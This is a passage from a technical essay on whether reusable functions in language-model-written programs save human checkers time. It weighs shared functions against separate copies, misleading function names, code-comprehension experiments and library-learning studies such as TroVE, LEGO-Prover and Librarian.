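Whether a shared function or separate copies are better depends on what the programs are for. If 20 results go into one report and a single error spoils it, the shared function gives a 97% chance of a sound report, compared with 54% for copies. A business that could cope with one wrong program but not 20 at once would be safer with copies. However, shared faults are easier to find later. If users have a 10% chance of noticing each wrong program, a fault shared by all 20 has an 88% chance of being noticed, compared with 10% for a fault in a single copy. One correction to the shared function then repairs all 20 programs.

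The shared function needs one check where the copies need 20, which leaves time for a second check of the function. If a second checker works independently and also misses 30% of faults, the probability that a fault remains falls to 0.009 and the expected number of wrong programs to 0.18. For the library of 11 functions at 60 seconds each, second checks add 11 minutes and raise the break-even point from 83 programs to 165, which seems worthwhile for a library with hundreds of callers.

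But two checkers are rarely independent, because some faults are hard for everybody. Suppose half of the faults are easy, so that each checker misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 50%. Each checker still misses 30% on average, but together they miss 13% of faults instead of 9%, and the expected number of wrong programs is 0.26. If the 30% were faults that no checker would spot, a second checker would add nothing, and running the function on test cases would be a better use of the time.

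It is equally doubtful that the copies fail independently. Engineers of safety-critical systems once hoped to make them more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote among the versions' outputs decides the answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the underlying assumption that separately written programs fail independently. According to the embedded-systems writer Jack Ganssle, 27 programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements, and each version went through a million tests. Many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption did not hold for their problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued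 that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the idea again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson studied human programmers, but it would be surprising if 20 copies from one model, with the same training and nearly the same prompt, had less in common than the work of 27 people. (TroVE's vote among 15 candidate programs has the same weakness, since a mistake that most of them share wins the vote.)

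The "half the risk in common" row of the table assumes that half of the expected errors come from a mistake that the model makes and the checker misses in every copy. The chance that all 20 programs are wrong is then 1.5%, half of what it is with a shared function. If all of the risk were common, the copies would fail exactly as a shared function does, but would need 20 times as much checking.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

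TroVE's functions have a name, a list of inputs and at best a one-sentence description, rather than a full contract, so a caller can easily break an unstated assumption. One example is `get_match_after_condition`, which finds a row and returns a value from the row below it.

The pandas table library labels rows 0, 1, 2 and so on when it loads a table, and each row keeps its label if the table is later sorted. The function adds one to the label of the matching row and uses the result as a position, counting from 0 at the top. On a freshly loaded table, labels and positions agree. Suppose the park's table lists 2016 first and 2013 last, and a program sorts it from oldest to newest before asking for the visitors in the year after 2014. The row for 2014 has label 2, so the function goes to position 3 and returns the figure for 2016 instead of 2015. The function's body would probably pass a check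 on ordinary tables, and the call looks right too.

The sorting might be hidden inside another library function, which sorts the table in place and returns a correct answer but leaves the rows in a new order for whatever runs next. Two functions that each work on their own can then give a wrong result together. For this reason, the contracts in Ardis and Clifton also list everything that a procedure may change, which they call its frame condition.

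The software engineer David Parnas put such assumptions at the centre of program design. According to a 2016 summary, the main claim of his *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (1971) is that the connections between the parts of a system are the assumptions they make about each other, not just the calls and shared data visible in the code. Good programmers use whatever they know, so a programmer who knows how another part works inside will come to depend on those details. In a reply to the summary, Parnas still held that developers should get documentation of an interface instead of the code behind it, but complained that people had stopped passing on information about the code without taking the time to document the interface.

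A developer of Hadoop, a system for storing data across many machines, added a case in the comments. The database HBase relied on writing to a Hadoop file from several threads at once. The Java specification did not require this to work, but it happened to. When Hadoop's developers added encryption, the new code did not support such writes, and HBase broke. The developers decided that Hadoop now had to support them, and fixed the new code.

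This makes *b* harder to determine than the formula suggests. A checker who reads a function's body without a contract can say that it looks right for the uses they have in mind, but a later caller may use the function differently. Writing the contract takes longer at first, but it lets people check every later call against explicit terms. Software can enforce some contracts.

### When a shared function changes

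An approval applies only to the code the checker read. If somebody edits a shared function afterwards, every program that calls it runs code the program's checker never saw, even though the program itself looks the same.

How long it takes to recheck a shared function after an edit depends on whether the edit changes the function's contract. Suppose a function has 20 callers and takes 60 seconds to check. It saves 160 seconds over the 20 programs, or 100 after subtracting its own check. If an edit keeps the contract, and the callers relied on nothing else, only the body needs rechecking, which takes another 60 seconds and leaves a saving of 40. If the edit changes the contract, someone also has to recheck all 20 programs at 17.5 seconds each. The rechecking then takes 410 seconds in total, about four times the 100 seconds saved.

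Without a shared function, if all 20 programs need the new behaviour, someone has to edit and check 20 primitive programs. That takes 510 seconds, so the shared function is still faster. If only one program needs the new behaviour, editing and checking its copy takes 25.5 seconds. Changing a shared function's contract for one caller is therefore slower, and a separate function for that caller would often be better.

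The break-even formula can include these costs. With *m* later edits to functions and *u* programs that need another look,

*N\** = ((*k* + *m*)·*b* + *u·c*) / (*a* − *c*)

If 11 functions take 60 seconds each to check, the break-even point is 83 programs. Six edits and one changed contract that affects 40 programs raise it to 215.

The number of modules a change affects depends on how the designer divided the program. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a program that prints every rotation of each line of a text in alphabetical order. The first had five modules, roughly one for each processing step, and all of them depended on how characters were stored in memory, so changing that format meant changing all five. The second had six modules, but only one depended on the storage format. The others called its functions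 to get characters, so the same change affected only that module. Parnas called the criterion behind the second design information hiding. He argued from a small example, and described his claim that the second design was easier to understand as a subjective judgement.

Parnas also found a mistake in the better design. One module's specification required the rotations to be in a particular order, although its callers didn't need it. This requirement ruled out a simpler version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start. Each unnecessary guarantee in a contract is one more thing that a later edit might break.

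*The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, by Parnas, Clements and Weiss, applied the idea to the flight software of a military aircraft, the A-7E. One goal was that only very unlikely changes should alter the interfaces of widely used modules, since those changes take the most time in the calculation above. With 25 modules or fewer, careful inspection may be enough to see what a change affects, but with hundreds they found this impossible and had to write a guide to the modules. TroVE has only 11 entries, but a library that grew with every project would eventually have too many to rely on inspection alone.

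### Options and layers

People often make a function reusable by adding options. `calc_rate_of_change` could gain one switch to report percentages, another to skip missing years and a third to average duplicate rows. Three on/off switches give eight combinations. If each combination took 60 seconds to check, the function would need 60 uses instead of eight to make up for the time spent checking it. A checker could look only at the combinations in use, but would then have to recheck the body the first time a call used a new one. Calls with more inputs also take longer to read, which raises *c*. Two plain functions are often quicker to check than one with a switch. Essence of Software's *An idea you need to know* recounts that Parnas listed components that serve two different functions among the flaws that make programs hard to extend or cut down.

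Libraries also grow in layers, with functions that call other functions. If every function has a contract, the checker can start at the bottom and check each body once, relying on the contracts of the functions it calls. This only works if no chain of calls leads back to where it started, which is why Parnas wanted the relation "uses" to form a hierarchy. (Hoare's rules do allow a function to call itself, by letting the proof of the body assume the contract for the inner call.) Without contracts, the checker has to follow every call down. If a function calls two others, and each of those calls two more, the checker has to read seven bodies before approving the top one.

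Errors also accumulate across layers. If a program depends on ten functions, directly or indirectly, and each has an independent 3% chance of a remaining fault, the chance that at least one is faulty is 26%.

Sometimes the lowest-level function doesn't guarantee a correct result. For questions about images, TroVE wrote a function called `get_object_region`, which calls a neural network to locate an object in a picture and another function to crop the picture to that area. Someone who reads `get_object_region` can confirm that it crops whatever area the network returns, but not that the area contains the right object, so a person still has to look at the picture every time.

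## How a named function changes what a reader sees

The break-even calculation assumes a known time for checking a call. That time depends on how much a person learns from the function's name and on whether they read the body anyway. Researchers have studied both since the 1970s, mostly by timing people on small programs, and their results conflict.

### Reading up from the lines and down from the name

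In bottom-up reading, a person works out what each line does and puts the results together. Someone who reads the five-line park program this way recognises a rate of change only at the division in the last line. *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior* (Shneiderman and Mayer, 1979) models a programmer as having a long-term store of knowledge and a working memory in which they build a solution. The stored knowledge is partly syntactic, such as how Python selects a row, and partly semantic, such as what a rate of change is. Until the reader recognises the calculation, they have to remember what `row_a`, `row_b`, `start` and `end` stand for. Afterwards they can treat all five lines as one step, which psychologists call chunking.

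In top-down reading, a person guesses what the code does and then looks for lines that confirm the guess. The guess often comes from a beacon, a feature that the reader recognises as a sign of the code's purpose. For example, a reader who sees the function name `calc_rate_of_change` expects a subtraction and a division by the number of years, and can look for those in the body or skip the body entirely. Whoever chose the name has already grouped those lines into a chunk, so the reader doesn't have to. Variable names and comments can also act as beacons, though *Program Comprehension* (1995) notes that a program may contain no such hints.

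Ruven Brooks described top-down reading as a cycle of guessing what the code does, testing the guess and refining it. In *Analysis of experiences with modifying computer programs*, Lakhotia wrote that this description fitted his own work on large programs written by other people and explained why his students performed differently, though this is one person's account of his own habits. In *An exploratory study of program comprehension strategies*, Corritore and Wiedenbeck had 30 experts study and modify a program in two sessions a week apart, and found that they read both top-down and bottom-up.

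A name saves reading only if people don't go and read the body as well. Suppose some lines take *L* seconds to read in place. If a programmer moves them into a function, each reader spends *n* seconds on the name. A share *q* of readers also spend *j* seconds finding the body and coming back, plus *L* seconds reading it. On average, the function saves time when

*L* > (*n* + *q·j*) / (1 − *q*)

If reading a function's name takes two seconds, going to its body takes five, and half of readers go there, then moving lines into a function saves time on average only when the lines take more than nine seconds to read. If nine out of ten readers go to the body, the lines must take more than 65 seconds. If everyone does, the function only adds time, unless knowing the name makes the body quicker to read. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that very short functions should slow readers down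 and longer ones should help.

### Eight small programs and an eye tracker

*Refactoring for Novices in Java* (da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements. It compares extracting, which moves lines into a method of their own (Java's word for a function), with inlining, which puts the lines back where the call was. Thirty-two undergraduates with an average of a year's experience in Java each read eight programs of 6 to 18 lines and said aloud what number each program would print, while a camera tracked their eyes. Four of the programs had an extracted method and four had everything in one block. Nobody saw both versions of a task, so 16 people read each version.

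The times below are medians. The last column covers only the lines that extraction changed.

| Task | What the method contains | Inlined | Extracted | Change, whole program | Change, affected lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a square | one line | 7.7 s | 14.9 s | +94% | +167% |
| Sum of the numbers up to *n* | one line | 15.9 s | 30.9 s | +94% | +146% |
| Check if even | one line, called from a loop | 28.3 s | 36.3 s | +28% | +108% |
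| Count multiples of three | loop with a test | 39.2 s | 49.0 s | +25% | +52% |
| Count the digits | loop | 66.4 s | 38.2 s | −42% | −25% |
| Factorial | loop | 81.3 s | 22.1 s | −73% | −79% |
| Highest grade | loop with a test | 92.6 s | 32.3 s | −65% | −70% |
| Next prime | loop with a test | 132.6 s | 61.6 s | −54% | −56% |

The paper's headline figures, a cut of up to 78.8% and a rise of up to 166.9%, are for time spent on the affected lines. For the square, that time rose from 2.5 seconds to 6.9. People had more to look at in the extracted version, which has a call and a whole method where the inlined version has one affected line. The whole-program times are a fairer comparison. Extraction saved 59 seconds on the factorial and added 7 on the square. The difference in whole-program time was statistically significant only for the square, the sum and the factorial.

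Extracting a method slowed readers down on every program that took them under 40 seconds when written as one block, and sped them up on every program that took over a minute. Readers were slower on all three tasks with a single line of logic. In the program that checks for even numbers, the loop called the method on every pass, so readers had to keep leaving the loop and coming back. The result for counting multiples of three is harder to explain. Its loop and test look much like those for the highest grade, but the median time rose by a quarter, though that could be chance.

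Extraction may have helped accuracy more than speed. Participants could try again after a wrong answer, and over four programs they averaged 5.2 attempts with inlined code and 4.7 with extracted methods, or about 1.2 and 0.7 wrong answers. That difference is on the edge of statistical significance. On the multiples-of-three task, people took longer with the extracted version, but all of them got it right on the first try. The TroVE evaluators were also more accurate when programs had helper functions, even when they were slower.

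The results for single tasks are less reliable than they look, because different people read the two versions of each task. The same 16 people seem to have read the extracted versions of the factorial, highest grade, next prime and sum, and the inlined versions of the other four. If they were the quicker group, extraction would appear to help on the first four tasks and to hurt on the others, and six of the eight tasks fit that pattern. A difference in speed between the groups can't be the whole explanation, since those 16 people took twice as long as the others on the sum, but it could exaggerate several of the results. Analysing tasks one by one may also violate the experiment's design, as the paper acknowledges. Comparing all the extracted programs with all the inlined ones balances the groups. In that comparison, four programs took 177.5 seconds with extracted methods and 191.8 without,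 a 7% difference that could easily be chance.

### Skipping the body and reading it faster

The eye movements suggest how a name saved time on the factorial. The inlined loop makes four passes, but participants looked back and forth between its two main lines almost three times as often as four passes would require. With the extracted method, they did so about half as often. The median number of backward eye movements in the affected lines fell from 52 to 8. Participants who knew from the name that the loop computed a factorial presumably had less to work out.

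Some people barely read the body of a named function. One participant reported using "only the name of the method and the input" to find an answer. Anyone who knows what a factorial is can see `calculaFatorial(5)` (the names were in Portuguese) and answer 120. More often, participants said they looked at the method. They described checking it on 22 tasks and not needing to on three. Of the 12 who said the name helped them count multiples of three, nine also checked the body. One explained, "You cannot always trust the code others wrote".

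A checker who saves time by skipping a function's body can miss a fault that they might catch by reading it, even quickly. If the factorial's loop stopped one step early because someone had typed `<` instead of `<=`, the program would print 24, but a person who relied on the name would still say 120. Every name in the experiment was accurate, so trusting a name never led anyone to a wrong answer. Even a person who reads the body may be more likely to overlook a fault when they already expect a factorial, but the experiment didn't test this.

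People's preferences don't show which version they read faster. In a survey of 58 other novices, 85% preferred the extracted factorial, which fits the experiment's timings. But 55% preferred the extracted square, against 41% for the inlined one, although the extracted version had taken the experiment's participants nearly twice as long. Those participants rated the extracted sum easier, yet they were slower on it and needed more attempts. Their difficulty ratings differed significantly between versions only for the highest-grade task. The survey preferences aren't necessarily mistaken, since people gave reasons such as reuse and easier extension, which a reading test doesn't measure. But a team that asks its developers whether helper functions make code quicker to check may get the wrong answer.

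Experienced programmers may get more from names than novices do. Da Costa and colleagues cite work by Crosby and colleagues in which experts used beacons to direct their attention, while novices hardly distinguished one part of a program from another. They also describe a brain-scanning study of 11 people by Siegmund and colleagues, in which meaningful cues made code easier to understand. In a study by Hofmeister and colleagues, 72 professional C# developers found defects 19% faster when names were full words than when they were single letters or abbreviations. That task is closer to code checking than most, but the study tested the wording of names, not the use of functions. However, Abid and colleagues tracked the eyes of 18 developers summarising Java methods and found that they looked more at the bodies than at the line giving the name and inputs, which suggests that developers don't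 rely on the name alone to learn what a method does.

### Larger programs, divided and undivided

When a program fits on one screen, a reader can find a method's code at a glance. In a larger program, the reader may have to open another file to find it, but can also skip far more lines.

Woodfield, Dunsmore and Shen (1981), in *The Effect of Modularization and Comments on Program Comprehension*, gave each of 48 experienced programmers one of eight versions of a program and a 20-question quiz about it. The program was either undivided or divided in one of three ways, and each of these four forms came with and without comments. People whose version had comments answered more questions. One form divided the program into abstract data types, which group a kind of data with the functions that work on it, much as Parnas recommended. People who read that form did significantly better than those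 who read any other, including the other two divided ones. The benefit of dividing the program evidently depended on where the boundaries fell. If the programmers were split evenly, only 12 read each form.

In 1986, Korson and Vaishnavi found a much larger effect when they timed programmers changing a stock and sales program. One version had about 1,000 lines. In the other, the researchers had replaced every function call with the function's body, which brought it to about 1,400 lines. The changes took an average of 19.3 minutes with functions and 85.9 without. Brooks, Roper and colleagues repeated the experiment, and recall in *Replication's Role in Software Engineering* (2008) that they expected to confirm the result easily. Their averages were 48 minutes with functions and 59.1 without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

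They found two likely reasons. Random assignment had given the undivided program to the more able people, since all nine were among the 12 fastest in a preliminary test. People also worked in different ways. The four slowest with the divided program tried to understand more of the code than the change required, while the two fastest with the undivided one admitted they didn't really understand it. People can sometimes change code successfully without understanding it, but they need that understanding to verify it.

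The Shape of Code's *Modular vs. monolithic programs* (2019) re-analysed Korson's published times, from seven people in industry and nine students across four experiments. The gap between versions was about twice as large as the gap between people, or 1.5 times as large with two very slow participants excluded. The blog's author had never before found a technique that mattered more than who was using it. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the effect of practice can't be separated out. The author found it odd that participants in the repeat were slower than Korson's participants on the divided program but faster on the undivided one. The uneven assignment Brooks and colleagues discovered would explain at least part of this pattern.

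Korson's comparison also measures more than reading, because replacing function calls with the functions' code creates copies that may all need the same edit. Korson designed the experiment around changes that the divided program kept in one place, so it is stronger evidence that functions help with maintenance than that they help with checking.

Results for editing and understanding differed in a more recent experiment. In *An Experiment on the Effects of Modularity on Code Modification and Understanding*, Tempero, Blincoe and Lottridge (2023) gave 40 students half an hour to change the order in which a Java program listed its results. The order was set by a one-line method in the more modular design and by ten lines inside a 65-line method in the other. Nine of 20 students succeeded with the more modular design, compared with three of 20 with the other (*p* = 0.038, though an exact test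 on the same counts gives about 0.08).

Yet the students tended to understand the more modular design less well. They correctly answered an average of 2.4 out of four questions about which classes and methods did what, against 3.0 for the other design (*p* = 0.07). All seven who fully understood the modular design made the change successfully, compared with three of the 11 who fully understood the other. The two designs were former students' coursework and differed in many other respects, including the number of classes. The lower scores seem to conflict with the 1981 quiz results, but that quiz had experienced participants and different questions. Tempero and colleagues expect understanding to improve with experience.

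Even if dividing a program helps, developers don't agree on how finely to do it. In *How Developers Extract Functions* (Braver and Feitelson, 2022), 23 people divided up the same 208 lines of production code, which had been flattened into one function. They each created between 3 and 10 functions and moved 37% to 95% of the code into them. Robert Martin's well-known manual *Clean Code* advises making functions as small as possible, but Martin admits in a passage quoted by Braver and Feitelson that he can't cite research to support this. The one-line methods that slowed down the Java novices are evidence against his advice, at least for beginners.

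All of this is indirect evidence about checking. None of the experiments used code written by a language model, and all except Hofmeister's had people predict outputs, answer questions, summarise methods or make changes. Von Mayrhauser (1995), in a survey of theories of how people understand programs, questioned whether results from small programs hold for large ones. She also noted that most theories assume the reader wants to understand all of the code. A checker mainly wants to know whether anything is wrong with it.

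### A name that leaves out a step

Accurate names are the easy case. Among the functions that TroVE wrote for mathematics questions, Wang and colleagues print this one:

```python
def calculate_remainder(numbers, modulus):
    product = 1
    for number in numbers:
        product *= number
    return product % modulus
```

(The last line of the printed listing appears to have `produce` instead of `product`. No variable has that name, so every call would crash, and TroVE discards programs that crash. It is presumably a misprint.)

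The function multiplies all the numbers together and returns the remainder when it divides the result by `modulus`. Nobody could guess the multiplication from the name. Suppose the question asks for the remainder when 17 + 18 + 19 is divided by 7, and a model answers with

```python
answer = calculate_remainder([17, 18, 19], 7)
```

The sum is 54, so the right answer is 5, but the function multiplies 17 × 18 × 19 to get 5,814 and returns 4. A checker who trusts the name sees the right three numbers, the right divisor and a function name that matches a word in the question, and approves the program. Reading the call more slowly wouldn't help, because nothing in it is visibly wrong.

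Trusting the name can also lead a checker to reject correct code. The call `calculate_remainder([7, 9, 13], 10)` correctly returns 9, the last digit of 7 × 9 × 13, but a checker who looks for a multiplication and can't find one might reject it.

The function does calculate a remainder, so its name is incomplete rather than false, which makes the problem harder to notice. The model probably wrote it for a question about a product, where the name made sense. The only clue at the call site is the list, since a remainder normally needs just one number to divide. A quick test might not reveal the multiplication either. With a single number in the list, the function returns the remainder a reader would expect, and with 1, 2 and 3 the sum and the product are both 6.

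A model that picks functions from a library could misunderstand the name in the same way as the person who checks its work. The checker would then accept a wrong call because of the same misunderstanding that led the model to make it. The six evaluators in the timing study never saw this function, because they judged only answers about tables.

Renaming the function `remainder_of_product` would make the multiplication visible to everyone who reads a call. Under the current name, a checker who has read the body has to remember the multiplication at every later call, and a new checker has to discover it again. But a name can't include every detail. A reader can't tell from the four words in `get_match_after_condition` that the function can return the wrong row after someone sorts the table.

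## Whether models write functions that are used again

A clear function name saves a checker time only if the function is reused. In the break-even example, a function that took 60 seconds to check and saved 8 seconds per call had to be called eight times before it saved time overall. For more than a decade, computer scientists have worked on library learning, which tries to make systems build their own libraries of reusable functions while solving many problems or rewriting many programs.

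### From finding repetition to predicting it

Kevin Ellis and colleagues established this approach in 2021 with DreamCoder, which alternates between two phases. In the "wake" phase, a neural network guides a search for small programs that solve tasks such as editing text or drawing shapes. In the "sleep" phase, the system looks for code that recurs in those programs and turns it into library functions. The next search is quicker because a program that once needed many steps may need only a few calls to these functions.

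Later systems improved parts of this cycle. Stitch finds recurring pieces much more efficiently by looking for the functions that would make the whole collection of programs as short as possible. LAPS uses plain-language task descriptions to guide the search. LILO combines Stitch with a language model that also documents the functions, which should help anyone reading a call to one. According to *SkillComposer* (2026), all of these systems worked on fixed collections of programs in functional programming languages. *SkillComposer* instead builds its library from robot programs that a user has already accepted.

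Once language models could write ordinary Python, researchers began to build function libraries by prompting alone. LATM has a model write one helper function for each kind of task, and CRAFT adds steps that test functions and remove duplicates. TroVE, the system in the timing study, also builds its library by prompting alone.

These newer systems often write a function much earlier than DreamCoder would. DreamCoder and Stitch create a function after finding the same code in several programs, so it has several uses from the start. TroVE's model writes a function while working on one question, when it is still uncertain whether other questions will need it. If no other question does, the function is used only once.

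### Scoring a library by its length

DreamCoder, Stitch and their successors share a principle: a good library makes the library and the programs shorter in total. Kovačič and colleagues apply it to Python in Librarian, a system for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Librarian groups similar programs, has a language model propose eight ways to rewrite each group around shared functions, and keeps the proposal with the lowest score. The score is

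−log *p*(library) + the sum over all programs of −log *p*(program | library)

Here *p* is the probability that a second language model assigns to a piece of text. With logarithms to base 2, the score is a length in bits. A text with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a length of 10 bits, and a less probable text has more bits. The bar in the second term means that the model is given the library before it predicts the program. A call to a library function is then easy to predict, so it adds few bits. If a rewritten program passes fewer tests than the original, the score is infinite and Librarian rejects the proposal.

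Counting words or symbols alone would reward cramped code. Kovačič and colleagues mention Perl Golf, a game in which people write the shortest Perl program they can, with famously unreadable results. In their tests, minimising the description length also reduced the amount of text and the number of paths through the code, but minimising either of those did not minimise the description length.

The score has the same form as the break-even formula, with bits in place of seconds. In an invented example, the code for a rate of change takes 100 bits each time a program writes it out in full, the function takes 120 bits to define, and each call takes 30 bits. For *N* programs, the total is 100*N* without the function and 120 + 30*N* with it, so the function shortens the total from the second use. A person in the earlier example needed eight uses to break even. A system that minimises length can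 therefore keep many functions that take a checker more time than they save.

The gap arises because a definition is about as long as the code it replaces but takes a person much longer to check, since it also has to work for future callers. Judging code by length also penalizes some things that help a checker, such as the name `remainder_of_product`, which is longer than `calculate_remainder`, or a written contract, which adds several lines. A common mistake may be as predictable to a language model as correct code, in which case only the tests can rule it out.

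Kovačič and colleagues compared the score with human judgement. Four people chose the refactoring they preferred from pairs covering 19 problems, and their choices agreed with description length better than with the other two measures. But the judges had co-written the paper, although they didn't know the scores, and they were told that the functions' reusability mattered most. Nobody timed them or planted any faults, so the result supports description length as a measure of good library design but is little evidence of how quickly or accurately people check the code.

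### Almost no reuse in mathematics

The first counts of actual reuse were low. In 2024, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found only three cases across 3,201 mathematics problems in which TroVE reused a function, and these involved just two functions, `is_prime` and `is_perfect_square`. TroVE's final libraries held 13 other functions that never reappeared in a correct solution. In four of the seven subjects, including algebra and geometry, TroVE learned no functions.

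The researchers then switched off IMPORT mode, so the model never saw the library, and kept the number of attempts at 15. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tried, significantly in two. They suspect the problems have little in common beyond what Python's standard libraries already provide. If so, a better model wouldn't help, because there would be nothing left to put in a library.

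LEGO-Prover did no better at reuse. It turns proofs in English into formal ones that a program called Isabelle can check, and it stores lemmas, or intermediate results, for use in later proofs. It learned more than 20,000 lemmas. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that the model was given 1,233 of them in its final attempts at the problems it solved, and that exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions.

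Many of the lemmas were too specific to be useful twice. One states that the product of `2^(2^k) + 3^(2^k)` for *k* from 0 to *n* − 1 is `3^(2^n) − 2^(2^n)`. The model used it to solve a competition problem about that product, and it is hard to think of another problem that would need it. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran LEGO-Prover with five newer models for their 2026 paper, they again found only one lemma reused word for word. It was the rule that `(a^m)^n = a^(mn)`, which the models could surely have produced without a stored lemma.

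They also looked for looser reuse, in which the model adapts an old lemma instead of copying it. The model often borrowed heavily from a stored lemma when writing a proof, but it hardly ever borrowed from the same lemma for more than one proof.

### Equal numbers of attempts

If TroVE and LEGO-Prover hardly used their libraries, the most likely reason they scored better than simpler methods is that they had more attempts. Sesterhenn and colleagues gave PRIMITIVE, the method without a library, the same 15 attempts per mathematics problem as TroVE, and its accuracy rose from the published 12% to 24%. TroVE's published accuracy was 20%. It reached 22% when they re-ran it, and 25% after they replaced its two rounds of voting with one. The final one-point difference between TroVE and PRIMITIVE was not statistically significant.

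The vote didn't obscure a benefit from TroVE either. Sesterhenn and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the 15 attempts was right, which is the score a perfect judge would get by choosing among them. It was 44% for TroVE and 43% for PRIMITIVE.

Similarly, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) reports that each LEGO-Prover attempt took about 6 to 14 times as much computing as an attempt by the simpler system it had beaten. With equal computing, the simpler system matched or beat LEGO-Prover with all three models tested. The 2026 paper found an exception with Llama 3.1, where LEGO-Prover solved 15.7% of problems and the simpler system solved 8.2% using about the same amount of computing. Reuse didn't explain this result, because with its full computing budget LEGO-Prover solved 29.0% of problems when it could pass lemmas from one problem to another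 and 30.9% when it couldn't.

These results undercut the claim that a library makes the model more accurate, but they don't test whether a library makes programs easier for people to check. Sesterhenn and colleagues worked mainly on mathematics problems and involved no human checkers, while the timing study used questions about tables. A library could leave the model's accuracy unchanged and still give people less to read, as long as programs kept reusing the same functions.

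If the library does not help the model at equal compute, the only benefit of building it is the time it saves the checker. On tables, the library may even have made results worse. In the 2026 paper, plain prompting with 15 attempts beat TroVE on all three table datasets with both models tested, by between 1 and 7 percentage points.

### On tables, the same functions hundreds of times

Models reused functions far more often on tables than on mathematics problems. For the 2026 paper, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted reuse in every correct IMPORT attempt, which is more generous than counting it only in the program TroVE finally chose. CodeLlama reused functions 321 times in 48,015 attempts (0.7%) on the mathematics problems, while Llama 3.1 did so about 6,000 times in 65,160 attempts (9%) on WTQ, a table dataset. The difference in models may explain part of the gap, but CodeLlama also reused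 functions thousands of times on another table dataset.

Most of the functions in the WTQ table seem to be used often enough to justify a minute of checking. The table lists 24 functions over three runs, led by `get_num_listings` with 938 reuses. The model made five IMPORT attempts per question, so if each reuse counts one program, those 938 reuses must come from at least 188 questions. By the same reasoning, 18 of the 24 functions were used on at least nine questions each, more than the eight uses in the break-even example. A checker might see fewer uses, because they would see only the one program that TroVE chose for each question, which might not be an IMPORT program.

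They are also very simple. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues print three functions picked at random from TroVE's libraries. The first divides one whole number by another, and the second tests whether a number is a multiple of 12. The third is

```python
def is_cube(x):
    return x ** 3 == x
```

This function tests whether a number equals its own cube, which is true only of −1, 0 and 1. It returns `False` for 8, which is the cube of 2. Reading the body carefully should reveal the mistake within seconds, but a reader who trusts the name will miss it at every call. Very short functions are quick to check, but a call to one replaces so little code that it can't save much reading.

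A system can also reuse functions often without helping a reader. AgentOptimizer, which the 2026 paper also tested, builds a library from 20 practice problems and then uses it on new ones. Its functions reappeared regularly, but among the most popular were `solve_math_problem` and `evaluate_expression`, most of which just pass their input to a standard algebra package. Such a name doesn't tell the checker which calculation the program performs. The details have moved into the inputs, and the checker has to work through them at every call. (AgentOptimizer was no more accurate than the same model without a library. On geometry problems with GPT-4o, it scored 64% against 66% and cost nearly nine times as much.)

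### Rewriting programs that already exist

Librarian searches existing programs for shared functions, as DreamCoder did. Kovačič and colleagues tested it on collections of 30 solutions to programming-contest problems. It cut their description length by 47% and the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read, by 34%. The rewritten programs also passed more tests than the originals.

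The average library had about 10 functions. Excluding the 38% that were used only once, functions averaged nearly eight calls each, close to the number in the break-even example. Whether checking the whole library saves time overall depends on how much time each call saves. If checking each function takes 60 seconds and the library saves 8 seconds per program, a person would spend ten minutes checking the library to save four minutes on the 30 programs.

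Eight seconds is probably too low for these programs, though. They averaged 87 lines before refactoring, many times longer than an answer to a table question. Developers in the experiment by Baum and colleagues reviewed a small change at 220 lines an hour, and at that speed reading all 30 programs would take nearly 12 hours. If reading time falls in proportion to the number of tokens, a 34% cut would save about four hours, even for someone who reads the whole library. Nobody has timed people on Librarian's output, and dense library code may take longer per line, but shared functions seem more promising here than for short answers about tables.

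Coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves, did much worse at the same job. Kovačič and colleagues built MiniCode, a benchmark in which an agent has to move code shared by several programs into one library. On the contest programs, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the total description 7% longer, while one running the newer Claude Sonnet 4 made it 23% shorter.

Results were even worse on whole repositories. Kovačič and colleagues list 17 attempts by agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some together with OpenAI's o4-mini. Every attempt made the code longer, with a description length between 120% and 910% of the original. In some cases the agent wrote a library and imported it into the right place, but then wrote the same functions again instead of calling them, so a checker would have to read both the library and the copies.

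### Knowing what to share

An agent may fail to build a good library because it doesn't know which changes to make or because it can't carry them out. Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested these two abilities separately in *CODETASTE*. They collected 100 large refactorings that developers had made in open-source projects, changing an average of 2,600 lines across 92 files. For each refactoring, they wrote rules that detect the code patterns the developers removed or introduced. An agent's score is the share of those rules that its version satisfies, or zero if it breaks the project's tests.

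The best agent, running GPT-5.2, scored 69.6% when given a detailed description of the refactoring, but 7.9% when given only a few words about which area to improve. Asking it to write a plan first raised the lower score to 15.1%. When it wrote several plans and a judge that knew the developers' solution picked the closest one, it still reached only 20.6%, so its ideas seldom came close to what the developers had done.

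Some of the failures were plainly bad choices. One agent fixed a typo in a class name and ignored the wider problem. Another added a layer of code that kept old names working, to avoid updating hundreds of import statements.

But 7.9% probably understates the agents' judgement. The short descriptions averaged 38 characters, so many different refactorings could be sensible responses. People also disagreed when Braver and Feitelson asked 23 of them to divide up the same code. Thillen and colleagues did not test people on the vague version, so there is no human score to compare with the agents'. Creating shared functions was also only one of many kinds of refactoring in the test. Still, the large gap between the detailed and vague versions suggests that it would be practical for a person to decide what the library should contain and an agent to do the rewriting.

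### Copies that reviewers may not notice

Most agents spend their time adding features and fixing bugs, and nobody asks them to build a library. In this work, an existing function is reused only if the agent calls it instead of writing it again. Each unnecessary copy gives the person checking the code another function body to read, and the original is used one less time.

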